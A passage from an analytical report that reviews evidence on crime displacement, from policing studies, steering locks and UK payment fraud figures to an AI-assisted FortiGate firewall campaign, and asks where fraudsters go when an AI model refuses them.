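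The rate also depends on whether one counts observations or whole studies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a 1994 Dutch review by René Hesseling, who found some displacement in 33 of 55 studies, or 60%, but never as much as the crime prevented. An evaluator who checks several places or offences has several chances to find displacement, so the rate per study will be higher than the rate per observation. John Eck's 1993 review counted only substantial displacement and found it in three of 33 studies. An example of counting by observation is a British programme to regenerate poor neighbourhoods, where the Center reports that evaluators examined 383 surrounding zones and found displacement to 2% of them and diffusion to 23%.

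### The kinds of displacement closest to AI misuse

Almost half of Guerette and Bowers's observations concern whether crime moved to another place, and these account for two-thirds of all the diffusion they found. In the other 300 observations, displacement appears in 84 (28%) and diffusion in only 52 (17%). A fraudster blocked by one bank will probably look for another victim, another trick or another kind of fraud, and displacement was more common than diffusion for all three types of change. Switching to a rival chatbot is nominally a change of place, but it involves no travel, so it is more like picking up a different tool than a burglar's trip to another district.

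The counts for each kind are small, and the difference between eleven cases of displaced methods and six of diffusion could easily be due to chance. The combined difference, 84 against 52, would be unlikely to arise by chance if the observations were independent, but many of them come from the same studies.

A more serious problem is that evaluators may have looked harder for displacement than for wider benefits. Someone who installs better locks will worry that burglars may turn to car theft, but will seldom credit the locks if car theft falls. If so, the gap between 28% and 17% partly reflects what evaluators were worried about. The figures still don't support assuming that the encouraging results for neighbouring streets also apply to changes of target or method.

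A measure can also displace some crime and still greatly reduce the total. In one area where gates closed off alleys behind houses, burglars gradually switched to front doors and other ways in, but burglary fell substantially overall. An evaluator who checked only how burglars got in, or only the first months, would have misjudged the gates' effect.

### Policing in small areas

Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police operations. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed 44 evaluations of such operations, including extra patrols, crackdowns and projects to fix a particular local problem, in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. The original evaluators reported displacement to nearby areas in 39% of the studies and diffusion in 43%. They reached no conclusion about diffusion in 52% of the studies, but reached none about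 displacement in only 7%, which supports the suspicion that evaluators look harder for displacement than for diffusion.

For 16 of the studies, Bowers and colleagues had enough data to measure the size of the effect as well as tally the studies' conclusions. They used crime counts from before and after the operation for the treated area, its surroundings and a control area elsewhere to calculate an odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, where *a* and *b* are the crimes in the treated area before and after, and *c* and *d* are the crimes in the control area before and after. Suppose crime falls from 200 to 150 in the treated area and from 200 to 190 in the control area. The ratio is (200 × 190)/(150 × 200), or about 1.27, which means the treated area ended with 21% less crime than if it had followed the control area's trend. The same calculation for the surroundings gives a ratio above 1 if benefits spread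 and below 1 if crime moved in.

Some studies reported more than one figure, such as for two crime types or two neighbouring areas, so the researchers calculated the averages twice, once with the most favourable figures and once with the least favourable. The percentages below express their ratios as falls in crime relative to the control areas.

| Data used | Treated areas | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
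| Most favourable choices | 1.39 (28% fall) | 1.14 (12% fall) |
| Least favourable choices | 1.15 (13% fall) | 1.04 (4% fall) |
| Randomised trials only | 1.34 (25% fall) | 1.15 (13% fall) |

With the least favourable choices, the fall in crime in surrounding areas could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.13). The five randomised trials are the most encouraging evidence, because their results are the least likely to be explained by differences between areas. Operations that only added officers had no average effect on surrounding areas (a ratio of 1.00). Projects that tackled the causes of a local problem had a ratio of 1.07, but this difference could also be due to chance.

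Results for larger areas are similar. Across 20 pooled studies of interventions covering more than a few streets, crime fell on average in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion around them.

### A study built to find displacement

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) was designed to measure displacement, which most evaluators check for only as an afterthought. The researchers chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a lot of street prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence, and drew two rings around each. The police concentrated on the small areas and were told to give the rings no extra attention. Trained observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each and counted what they saw, so the results did not depend on anyone reporting a crime.

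Visible prostitution in the first area fell by almost 70% within a month. It also fell in the rings, by 38% to 64% after allowing for citywide trends. Visible drug activity in the second area fell by 55% in the first month. It declined in the rings too, but from such a low base that most of those declines could be due to chance.

Interviews with people the police had arrested help explain why so few moved. Only three prostitutes and six drug offenders, about one in ten of each group, said they had started working elsewhere. Most lived near where they worked. The women wanted to be where someone they knew could help them, and the dealers expected violence if they set up on another group's territory. Offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended or how long it would last, so some probably stayed away from streets where policing had not changed.

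The interviews revealed displacement that the observers could not see. It was fairly common for offenders to stay in the area and change their methods, for instance by arranging meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. Street counts therefore overstate how far prostitution itself fell, although Weisburd and colleagues argue that offenders who adapt like this probably do less business than before.

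Two other features limit how far the study applies to fraud. It has no results for property crime, because the researchers dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, where the police had carried out the plan too unevenly. The police also locked up many offenders for substantial periods. Some of them had presumably been offending in the rings too, so part of the apparent diffusion came from their absence. An AI company can't get that effect by closing a fraudster's account, because he is still free to commit fraud.

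### Why small studies miss displacement

Suppose a project prevents 50 crimes a year and 30% of them move, adding 15 crimes to a surrounding area that normally has 400. If crimes occur independently, the yearly count there will typically change by about 28 through chance alone, so an extra 15 would not stand out. Even if all 50 crimes moved, a standard significance test would miss the increase more often than not. An analyst would need to pool about 28 such projects to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 15 crimes per project. Real crime comes in clusters, which makes chance variation larger, so Bowers and colleagues doubled their standard errors.

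A finding of "no displacement" from a single small study means very little. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) makes this criticism of research on police patrols, where the typical study had fewer than 30 treated locations. Among nine larger and better studies, it counts six that point to diffusion and three to displacement.

### The Bogotá experiment

In a far larger test in 2016, Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets with crime problems to receive eight months of extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. Patrols on the 756 streets chosen for extra policing rose from about 92 minutes a day to about 169. The researchers then compared crime on tens of thousands of other streets by their distance from a treated one.

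The patrols and better services together prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. The patrols added an estimated 0.017 crimes to each street within 250 metres, but there were 52,095 such streets, so the total came to about 870. Together with a small increase around the streets that received better services, the estimated net effect was a rise of 813 crimes, or 2% of the city's total.

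| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated net change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crimes | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crimes | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −176 to +56 |

Each of these changes could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between property and violent crime, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. The published version of the study, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2%.

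The figure of 813 is not a usable estimate of displacement. It implies that preventing 100 crimes on the treated streets caused about 900 elsewhere, and it seems implausible that blocked offenders became nine times as active after moving to nearby streets. The estimated effect of the patrols on neighbouring streets also changed sign when Blattman and colleagues measured exposure by the number of treated streets nearby, instead of whether there were any. The Bogotá study does show that an effect too small to see on any one street can add up to more than the whole benefit of a programme. Fraud that moves from one bank to thousands of other firms could likewise outweigh the benefit without any of those firms noticing.

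The researchers explain the gap between property and violent crime by how long the motive lasts. A thief who wants a phone to sell still wants one in the next street, but a drunken fight may end when a patrol interrupts it. They cite two studies that fit this explanation, in which drug trafficking in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities after crackdowns and drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. Most AI-enabled fraud also has a lasting motive. Bogotá's patrols did not increase arrests, so, unlike in Jersey City, they did not remove additional offenders.

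### New cars and household gas

Britain's steering locks are the best-known case in which displacement cancelled nearly all of the gain. New cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9% to 5.1%, which means that about 158 of every 1,000 thefts moved to older cars, raising thefts of those cars by a fifth. Their owners were probably poorer on average, so the locks may have shifted losses to people less able to bear them. But if car theft would have risen without the locks, some of the extra thefts of older cars were not displaced.

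*Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, a report on the original research, concludes that owners would benefit fully only if the whole class of cars had locks at once. In the early 1970s a thief could still find a car without one on almost any street, but such cars became rarer as people scrapped them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced the theft of cars for temporary use, such as joyriding. An editor's note to Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, describes the success as lasting nearly thirty years in Britain and the United States and nearly forty in Germany, though an evaluation that ended in 1973 would have judged the locks a failure.

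Electronic immobilisers later had a similar effect, with fewer problems during their adoption. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that car theft in Australia and Canada fell first in the regions that adopted immobilisers first, and then nationally as immobilisers spread. Crime by adolescents fell disproportionately, as one would expect if better security mostly deters beginners.

Suicide provides the opposite case. Criminologists study it because reducing opportunity seems so unlikely to prevent it, given that the motive is extremely serious and other methods exist. Until the 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually replaced it with gas that did not, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714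 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age group and both sexes, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply. Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, re-examined the figures for 1950 to 1975 and concluded that a rise in overdoses partly offset the fall among women and younger men. But the annual total still fell by about 2,000, so substitution was far from complete.

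Scotland and the Netherlands also replaced their poisonous domestic gas, but the total number of suicides fell much less there. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that suicides by other methods happened to rise at the same time, which hid the benefit of the change. A sceptic could read the same rise as displacement. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many people would have used other methods if the gas had stayed poisonous, which the totals alone don't show. The same problem arises when misuse of one AI model falls while misuse of another rises.

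The two cases differ most obviously in coverage. The change of gas reached whole countries, and no household could opt out, whereas a thief in 1973 could choose between protected and unprotected cars. They also differ in how long the motive lasts. A suicidal crisis can pass before the person finds another method, but someone who wants to steal a car will keep wanting to until they find one they can take.

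### Metal detectors

Organised political groups are a harder test of crime prevention, because their motive does not fade and they can plan. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell after screening began, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose.

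A group that wants hostages and publicity can get both without an aeroplane, so these attacks were close substitutes even though they looked different. Whether the detectors reduced total harm depends on how many people each kind of attack hurt, which a count of attacks doesn't measure. For AI, the case is most relevant to state hackers and established criminal organisations, and has little bearing on a teenager with an image generator.

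### How far the record applies to AI

When street crime is displaced, it tends to move only a short distance. Offenders usually go to nearby places they already know, and they become less likely to move at all as the alternatives get farther away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this "familiarity decay." An unfamiliar street takes effort to learn and carries risks the offender cannot judge. In interviews published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

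The low rates of displacement between places are a poor guide to AI misuse. Distance and dealers' fear of rivals' territory were among the main reasons that crime in Jersey City stayed where it was. Distance hardly restrains online offenders, who can call another bank's helpline or type the same words into another company's chatbot just as easily. The fear of rivals' territory also has no obvious equivalent online, since fraudsters don't risk being attacked over which bank they call.

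Online offenders still prefer methods they know, so an evaluator should look for displaced crime among the targets and tools that need the least new learning, wherever in the world they are. These are the online equivalent of the ring around a treated area. Checking other customers of the same bank, or other users in the same country, would miss displacement, just as counting prostitutes on the street missed those who had started making appointments.

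The older studies may also have missed crime that moved online. The Center acknowledges that evaluators cannot detect displacement to offences that are hard to observe, such as internet fraud. If a shoplifter switched to online fraud in 2005 because a shop had installed cameras, an evaluation would have counted the drop in shoplifting as crime prevented. Nobody knows how common this was, but it makes the published displacement rates more likely to be too low than too high for offenders who want money.

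The record is more encouraging for casual offenders. The Center points out that someone who steals the odd item from a local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one when security improves, and that hotel guests who take clothes hangers won't seek out hotels where the hangers are easier to take. People who make sexual images of colleagues because a social network offered them the tool may be similar. Another tool is easy to find, but they would have to decide to look for one, and some won't.

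A forecaster considering a voice check at one bank could start from the 60% of studies in Hesseling's review that found some displacement, and the one in eleven in Eck's review that found a lot. The forecaster should raise both figures, because fraudulent callers want money and other banks have the same kind of helpline, which is very easy to reach. Steering locks on new cars are the closest precedent. The forecaster would have to judge how far to raise the figures, because the evidence above comes overwhelmingly from streets, homes and vehicles. If every bank adopted a delay on large payments, the change of household gas would be a better comparison, and there would be less reason to raise the figures.

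## Where attackers go when some victims are better protected

The longest record of displacement outside street crime comes from payment fraud, because banks have counted fraud by type for more than twenty years and have strengthened one protection at a time. British figures cover two large changes, the introduction of chip cards from 2004 and a 2024 rule that makes banks refund people who were tricked into sending money.

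### Chip cards

A thief who copies the magnetic stripe on a bank card can make a second card that works in shops. A chip is much harder to copy, and a PIN stops most thieves from using a card they have stolen. Neither stops a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website.

The table's 2004 losses come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), and its figures for 2006 to 2010 come from the trade site PYMNTS. Later figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, which compiles the report from its members' records. The 2004 figure for lost, stolen and intercepted cards is the total minus losses from the other types of fraud.

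| Losses on UK cards (£m) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 | 48 | 16 | 5 |
| Lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187 | 84 | 64 | 53 | 101 | 113 |
| Remote purchases (internet, phone, mail) | 151 | 213 | 328 | 227 | 506 | 424 |
| Accounts opened or taken over in another's name | 37 | 32 | 47 | 38 | 47 | 54 |
| Total | 504 | 427 | 610 | 365 | 671 | 595 |

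Chip and PIN looked like a failure in the 2008 figures. Total losses were £106 million higher than in 2004, and even counterfeit fraud had grown. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* explains that thieves were copying magnetic stripes in Britain and using the cloned cards in countries that had no chips yet. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* had already concluded from the previous year's losses that fraudsters had more than made up the money they lost to the chip.

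By 2010 the same scheme looked like a success, with total losses 28% lower than in 2004. Other countries had begun to adopt chips, which left fewer places to use a cloned card. Losses at British retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International.

The choice of year changes the estimate of displacement just as much. Chip and PIN targeted counterfeit, lost, stolen and intercepted cards. Losses on those cards were £82 million lower in 2008 than in 2004, while losses on remote purchases were £178 million higher. The rise was more than twice the fall, so displacement could have cancelled the whole gain. In 2010, the fall since 2004 was £216 million and the rise was £76 million. Even if displacement caused the entire rise, only about 35% of the prevented fraud had moved.

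Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because people were starting to shop online. The Global Treasurer reports that fraud losses on remote purchases grew by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping grew by 524%. Fraud per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45%, although the comparison is rough because remote purchases also include phone and mail orders.

Over two decades, chips almost ended card counterfeiting but did not permanently reduce the amount lost to card fraud. Losses in pounds were 18% higher in 2025 than in 2004, before adjusting for inflation. As a share of card spending, fraud fell from 0.084% in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025.

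The United States switched to chip cards later, mostly from 2015, so analysts could forecast from other countries' experience. King (2019) did this in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, using trends in Britain, France and Australia. Digital Transactions, summarizing King's paper in *In the Post-EMV World, Online Fraud May Decline*, reported that American fraud on remote purchases boomed as expected. But Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the rate of this fraud on debit cards rose gradually over a decade, with no immediate surge. Both can be right, because losses can rise sharply while the share of spending lost to fraud barely changes, and Hayashi's figures leave out credit cards.

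Chips may also have blocked less fraud in America. Hayashi's *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) shows that the counterfeit fraud rate did not decline after the switch to chips on debit networks that approve and settle purchases in separate steps. Thieves who can still use cloned cards have little reason to change methods. On those networks, loss rates for in-person fraud fell for card-issuing banks but rose for merchants and cardholders, so a bank that looked only at its own losses would have seen an improvement.

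Who bears a loss also affects which protections get built. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of chip and PIN at £1 billion to £2 billion. It suggests that protecting remote purchases attracted much less investment because those losses were spread over many merchants, whereas losses in shops fell mainly on a few influential banks. Fraud then grew in remote purchases, where nobody had a strong reason to pay for protection.

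Card issuers eventually protected remote purchases too, by sending the cardholder a one-time passcode, but fraudsters now talk people into reading it out. The average loss per card fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance attributes the lower average to the passcodes. Under the break-even rule, cheaper AI labour would produce the same pattern, but the average had already fallen to £187 in 2020, before chatbots were widely available.

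### Persuading the customer to pay

A fraudster who cannot get into an account can still persuade its owner to send money. Banks call this authorised push payment fraud, or an authorised scam. UK Finance has comparable figures from 2020 and divides these scams by what the victim meant to do. In a redirected payment, the victim means to pay a real firm, bank or relative, but the money goes to an impostor. In the other kind, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is posing as a seller, investment broker or romantic partner.

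| UK losses (£m) | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud, including cards | 784 | 730 | 709 | 703 |
| Redirected payments | 220 | 284 | 198 | 139 |
| Payments to a dishonest payee | 201 | 299 | 262 | 437 |
| Total | 1,205 | 1,314 | 1,168 | 1,280 |

Since 2020, unauthorised fraud has fallen by 10% and authorised scams have risen by 37%. This fits the prediction that losses would build up in payments that customers approve. Total losses have risen by 6%.

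Whether the shift between the two kinds of scam looks like displacement depends on the starting year. Banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, which can expose an impostor but does not help when the victim intends to pay a fake broker. From 2021 to 2025, losses on redirected payments fell by £145 million and losses to dishonest payees rose by £138 million, which is consistent with displacement. From 2020 to 2025, however, the fall was £81 million and the rise £237 million. The blocked scams alone cannot explain so large a rise unless the offenders who switched also became much more productive.

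The offences are not very close substitutes either. Redirecting an invoice usually requires access to somebody's email, while a fake investment requires advertisements and weeks of patience. New offenders probably account for some of the growth. UK Finance also counts a scam when a bank confirms it, so the 2025 figures include investments that victims made years earlier.

Telephone banking is the nearest real counterpart to the voice check in the earlier example. Losses there fell from £29.6 million in 2016 to £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest on record, with about two-fifths of the fall coming in the last year. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to software that recognises customers' voices and partly to fewer people banking by phone. The obvious next move for a blocked caller is to ring customers and pose as their bank, but losses to people impersonating bank staff or police also fell,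 from £137 million in 2021 to £56 million.

These figures count against the prediction that cheap voice cloning would make voice-checked accounts an easy target. They are not conclusive, because UK Finance combines figures from banks that use voice recognition with figures from banks that don't. The figures for scams in which somebody poses as a firm's chief executive are also surprising, since this is the offence most associated with deepfakes in the news. Britain recorded 197 such scams in 2025, and losses halved to £5.6 million.

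### Making banks pay for scams

Before October 2024, some British banks refunded scam victims under a voluntary code. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then made refunds compulsory for consumers, charities and very small firms that pay through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. Refunds are capped at £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. A parallel rule covers CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. In the first 18 months, banks refunded 88% of the losses the rules covered, or £316 million, according to PSR (2026).

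In routine activity theory's terms, the rule gave the receiving bank a reason to act as a guardian. Before the rule, the bank lost little when one of its customers was a fraudster collecting stolen money. Some banks had become much better places to collect it than others, and the worst received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. This estimate covers scams that victims reported within six months. If scams reported later declined as much, Frontier puts the fall at £91 million.

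The five firms with the worst records for receiving scam money cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the best records cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier takes this as evidence that the rule caused much of the improvement, because the worst firms had the most to lose from it. Firms with unusually high or low rates in one year tend to be closer to average the next, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 94% fall. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

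Fraudsters could avoid the rule by having victims pay through routes it doesn't cover. Losses grew on every route in the table. The first two rows are Frontier's estimates for consumers, and the third is UK Finance's count for all customers.

| Route outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to accounts abroad | £21m | £60m | +£39m |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m | £153m | +£94m |
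| Transfers within the same bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | +£6.6m |

The cryptocurrency figure looks the worst but affects the sum least, because victims usually send money to an exchange by Faster Payment, and so most of those losses are already in the total that fell by 21%. That total excludes payments abroad, which had been roughly stable from 2020 to 2023. The consumer group Which? also singles out international and same-bank transfers as rising sharply and not covered by the rules.

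The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to the rule. Losses on payments abroad, for businesses and consumers combined, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. More than half of the increase had come by the end of 2024, when the rule was less than three months old. Banks had been tightening their controls since the regulator settled the details in December 2023, so some fraudsters may have moved early. Most of Frontier's interviewees believed that fraudsters were switching, but Frontier could not estimate how much of the growth the rule had caused.

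If the whole £39 million rise in consumer losses abroad was due to displacement, the net reduction would be £34 million a year, about 47% of the headline figure. That is less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that Frontier estimates the policies cost banks in prevention and administration. The net reduction would cover the high cost estimate only if less than about 44% of the rise was due to displacement, and the low estimate only if less than about 74% was.

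Frontier judges the net effect positive and calls its estimate conservative. It argues that scams would probably have grown without the rule, and the sum above excludes the distress that victims were spared. But victims whose losses moved abroad also lost the right to a refund, so a pound lost abroad may do more harm than the domestic loss it replaced.

Newer figures raise a different doubt about the fall Frontier found. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised scams in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, and that cases rose by 25%. Total payment fraud rose by 8%. Frontier says its figures fell while UK Finance's rose because it dates a scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. That is a good explanation for investment scams, which can take 18 months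 to come to light. It works less well for purchase scams, about 69% of the cases in the new figures, because buyers soon notice when their goods don't arrive.

Frontier had also seen the number of scam payments rise in the spring and summer of 2025, with small payments making up most of the increase. The rule may have reduced large thefts for longer than it reduced the number of victims. The PSR says the policy is working but concedes that "criminals are adapting".

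### The FortiGate campaign

National totals don't show what individual offenders did after failing. In early 2026, Amazon investigators found a server where an attacker had left plans, notes and lists of victims open to anyone. Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, published the findings in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the best-documented account so far of an attacker using AI to target many organisations and choosing among them.

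The attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium skill, probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February, they broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet. These firewalls had control pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and they accepted a guessable password with no second check, so the attacker did not need a software flaw. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help write the tools and plan the attacks. Inside some networks, the attacker copied password databases and targeted the backups, which is common preparation for ransomware.

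AWS found no preference for any industry. The firewalls were scattered across South and Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa and Northern Europe, as one would expect if the attacker tried every exposed device and broke into whichever ones they could. The ShinyHunters affiliates chose their victims in a similar way, by looking for keys that companies had left exposed.

Defences beyond the first password made a large difference. The attacker noted repeated failures against updated software and closed-off services, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". AI could supply a plan, but when a network didn't match it, the attacker struggled to adapt and moved on to softer targets.

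AWS's evidence cannot establish that strong defenses at some targets diverted the attacker to others, because the attacker might have hit the softer targets anyway. Whether displacement occurred depends on what limits the attacker.

Suppose a program tries passwords on 10,000 firewalls and opens 600. If the owners of 100 of those had added a second login check, the program would have opened 500. The owners of the other 500 would have been no worse off, because the program was going to try them all anyway. Now suppose the attacker has time to search only 50 of the 600 networks by hand for something to ransom. If ten of them turn out to be too difficult, the attacker moves on to ten more, whose owners would otherwise have escaped the search and any ransom demand.

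Protection therefore displaces attacks when attackers are short of labour, and much less when they aren't. The FortiGate break-ins resemble the first case, and the work inside the networks resembles the second. If AI takes over more of that work, each organisation's defences will divert fewer attacks to its neighbours, because the attacker will be able to attack them all. To test this on the campaign, an investigator would need to know how many exposed firewalls the attacker never tried, and whether new break-ins sped up after each failure.

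The attacker's carelessness made the evidence unusually good but may also make the case unrepresentative. More skilled attackers hide their notes and may be more persistent.

### Who is left soft

Some organisations have received protection against AI-assisted hacking before others. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Small firms, hospitals, schools and local councils outside the programme could not use the model to search their own systems.

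The usual reply is that most organisations run the same software. If a participant finds a flaw in a widely used program and its maker issues a patch, a village school gets the patch too. The FortiGate campaign offers some support for this. The attacker tried known flaws dating back as far as 2019, and some attempts failed because the victims had installed the patches, which didn't depend on any special access.

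A software repair protects only those who install it. It also lets attackers locate the flaw by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. An invented example shows how a repair can reduce total exposure while leaving some organisations worse off. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a hidden flaw, and attackers have a 30% chance of finding it within a year, so that on average 300 organisations are exposed. Now suppose a participant finds the flaw first and the maker repairs it. The chance that attackers learn of the flaw rises to 90%, but 900 organisations have installed the repair by then. The average number exposed falls to 90, all of them among the 100 that have not installed it, and each of those 100 is three times as likely to be exposed as before.

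On these figures, the repair reduces total exposure as long as fewer than a third of users are slow to install it. Some kinds of users are likely to be slower than others. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to update it, and a small school may have nobody responsible for updates. Automatic updates help such places more than another early-access programme would.

Shared repairs also don't fix weaknesses that belong to one organisation, such as those in a program a council commissioned for itself. The clearest example is the 600 firewalls, which were vulnerable because of how their owners had set them up, so a model that found every flaw in Fortinet's software would not have protected them. Some clusters of these firewalls appeared to belong either to large organisations or to companies that manage computers for many clients. A small organisation that pays such a company depends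 on the company's security, since one weak password there can expose every client and adding a second login check can protect them all.

AWS does not sort the campaign's victims by type, so we cannot tell whether hospitals, schools or councils suffered more than banks. Payment data provide slightly more evidence about firms. British banks recovered or refunded 46% of what business customers lost to authorised scams in 2025, against 64% for personal customers. The refund rule covers very small firms but not larger ones, which may explain part of the gap. Cases on business accounts rose by 13% in 2025 while losses fell by 11%, as the theory predicts if attackers are moving towards smaller firms. However, there were more cases in 2020 than in 2025, so this could equally be one year's fluctuation, and UK Finance does not publish the firms' sizes.

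Testing whether Glasswing reduces break-ins or moves them elsewhere would require comparing break-ins before and after April 2026 at three kinds of organisation: participants, outsiders that run the same software, and outsiders that depend on their own software. Break-ins should fall in both of the first two groups if shared repairs protect everyone who runs the software, and rise in the third if attackers are moving.

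### Faces at account opening

Many banks let people open an account by photographing an identity document and then filming their own face. Software compares the two and looks for signs that the face is live. A fraudster can try to defeat this with a deepfake or with a "selfie injection", which feeds the app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection and partnered with UK Finance on its report, list both among the ways criminals now get past identity checks, but they don't say how often either is used.

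A fraudster who wants a false account usually needs it to receive stolen money, so a better face check closes one way of cashing out. The easiest alternative may be a "money mule", a real person who lets criminals use their account and passes any face check because the face is genuine. In BioCatch's data from nine British institutions, reported mule activity rose by 16% in 2025. Criminals switching from fake faces to mules could explain the rise, but so could a general increase in scams, since all scams need somewhere to send the money.

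A criminal could also apply to a bank with a weaker check. The concentration of scam money at a few firms before 2024 suggests that many did. After the refund rule made receiving banks liable, scam money fell most at those firms, and there was no sign of an offsetting surge at the five firms that had received the least. This is encouraging, but the fall reflects all the controls the firms introduced, not just face checks.

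Two sets of British figures on identity crime show different trends. On card accounts, cases of someone applying in another person's name fell by 13% in 2025, and takeovers of existing accounts fell by 10%. But *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026), using figures from the fraud-prevention body Cifas, reports that fraud cases filed with a national database reached a record of more than 220,000 in the first half of 2026, driven by account takeover and identity fraud. The crime may have moved from cards to other kinds of account, or it may have grown after 2025. Neither source counts deepfake cases separately, so the effect of deepfake detection on these totals is unknown.

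### Older customers

Protections for older people depend heavily on someone noticing that something is wrong. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, bank branch and post office staff learn to recognise customers who may be acting on a fraudster's instructions, and call the police. In one case from April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came in to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. The police arrested both roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, through about 12,000 emergency calls.

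The figure is accurate only if customers who leave the branch with their money keep it. Police can easily arrest a roofer in a van, but a caller abroad who has spent weeks winning a customer's trust can ring again that evening and talk her through the payment on her phone. To know how much fraud the scheme prevents, banks would have to follow the same customers for some months and check whether they paid another way.

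Scam losses on payments made in bank branches fell from £57 million in 2021 to £36 million in 2025, while losses through mobile banking rose from £173 million to £302 million. Most of this shift probably reflects where people now bank. The average scam payment was about £6,800 in a branch, compared with roughly £740 through mobile banking, so branch clerks still oversee some of the largest single payments, but fewer customers now deal with a clerk.

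Online, banks have to work out for themselves who needs extra care. Police forces can warn them about a vulnerable customer, but sent only 741 such warnings in 2025. Under the refund rule, a bank cannot reject a vulnerable victim's claim for carelessness. Frontier found that the share of claims in which banks recognised the victim as vulnerable ranged from 2% at one firm to 38% at another. That gap is too wide to reflect differences between their customers alone, so an older person's protection depends partly on which bank she uses.

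Neither UK Finance nor Frontier breaks losses down by the victim's age. The FBI does, and its figures for people aged 60 or over rose steeply in 2025, but they don't show which victims were protected by a clerk, a relative or a payment delay. Without that information, nobody can tell whether protecting some older people has led callers to target others who live alone and bank by phone.

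## Where users go when one AI model refuses them

When a chatbot refuses to help a fraudster, he still has his victim and needs only a new tool. He can try to get an AI model's help another way, go back to the tools he used before AI, or give up.

An AI company can see that its model refused a user but rarely what the user does next, so the evidence on where refused users go is indirect. The best-measured precedents are cases where offenders lost other suppliers they relied on, such as websites that sell cyberattacks and online drug markets.

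### Shutting down attack services

Booters are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it fails. A month of unlimited attacks costs about $20. Like chatbots, booters let unskilled people do technical things using a system somebody else runs. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game.

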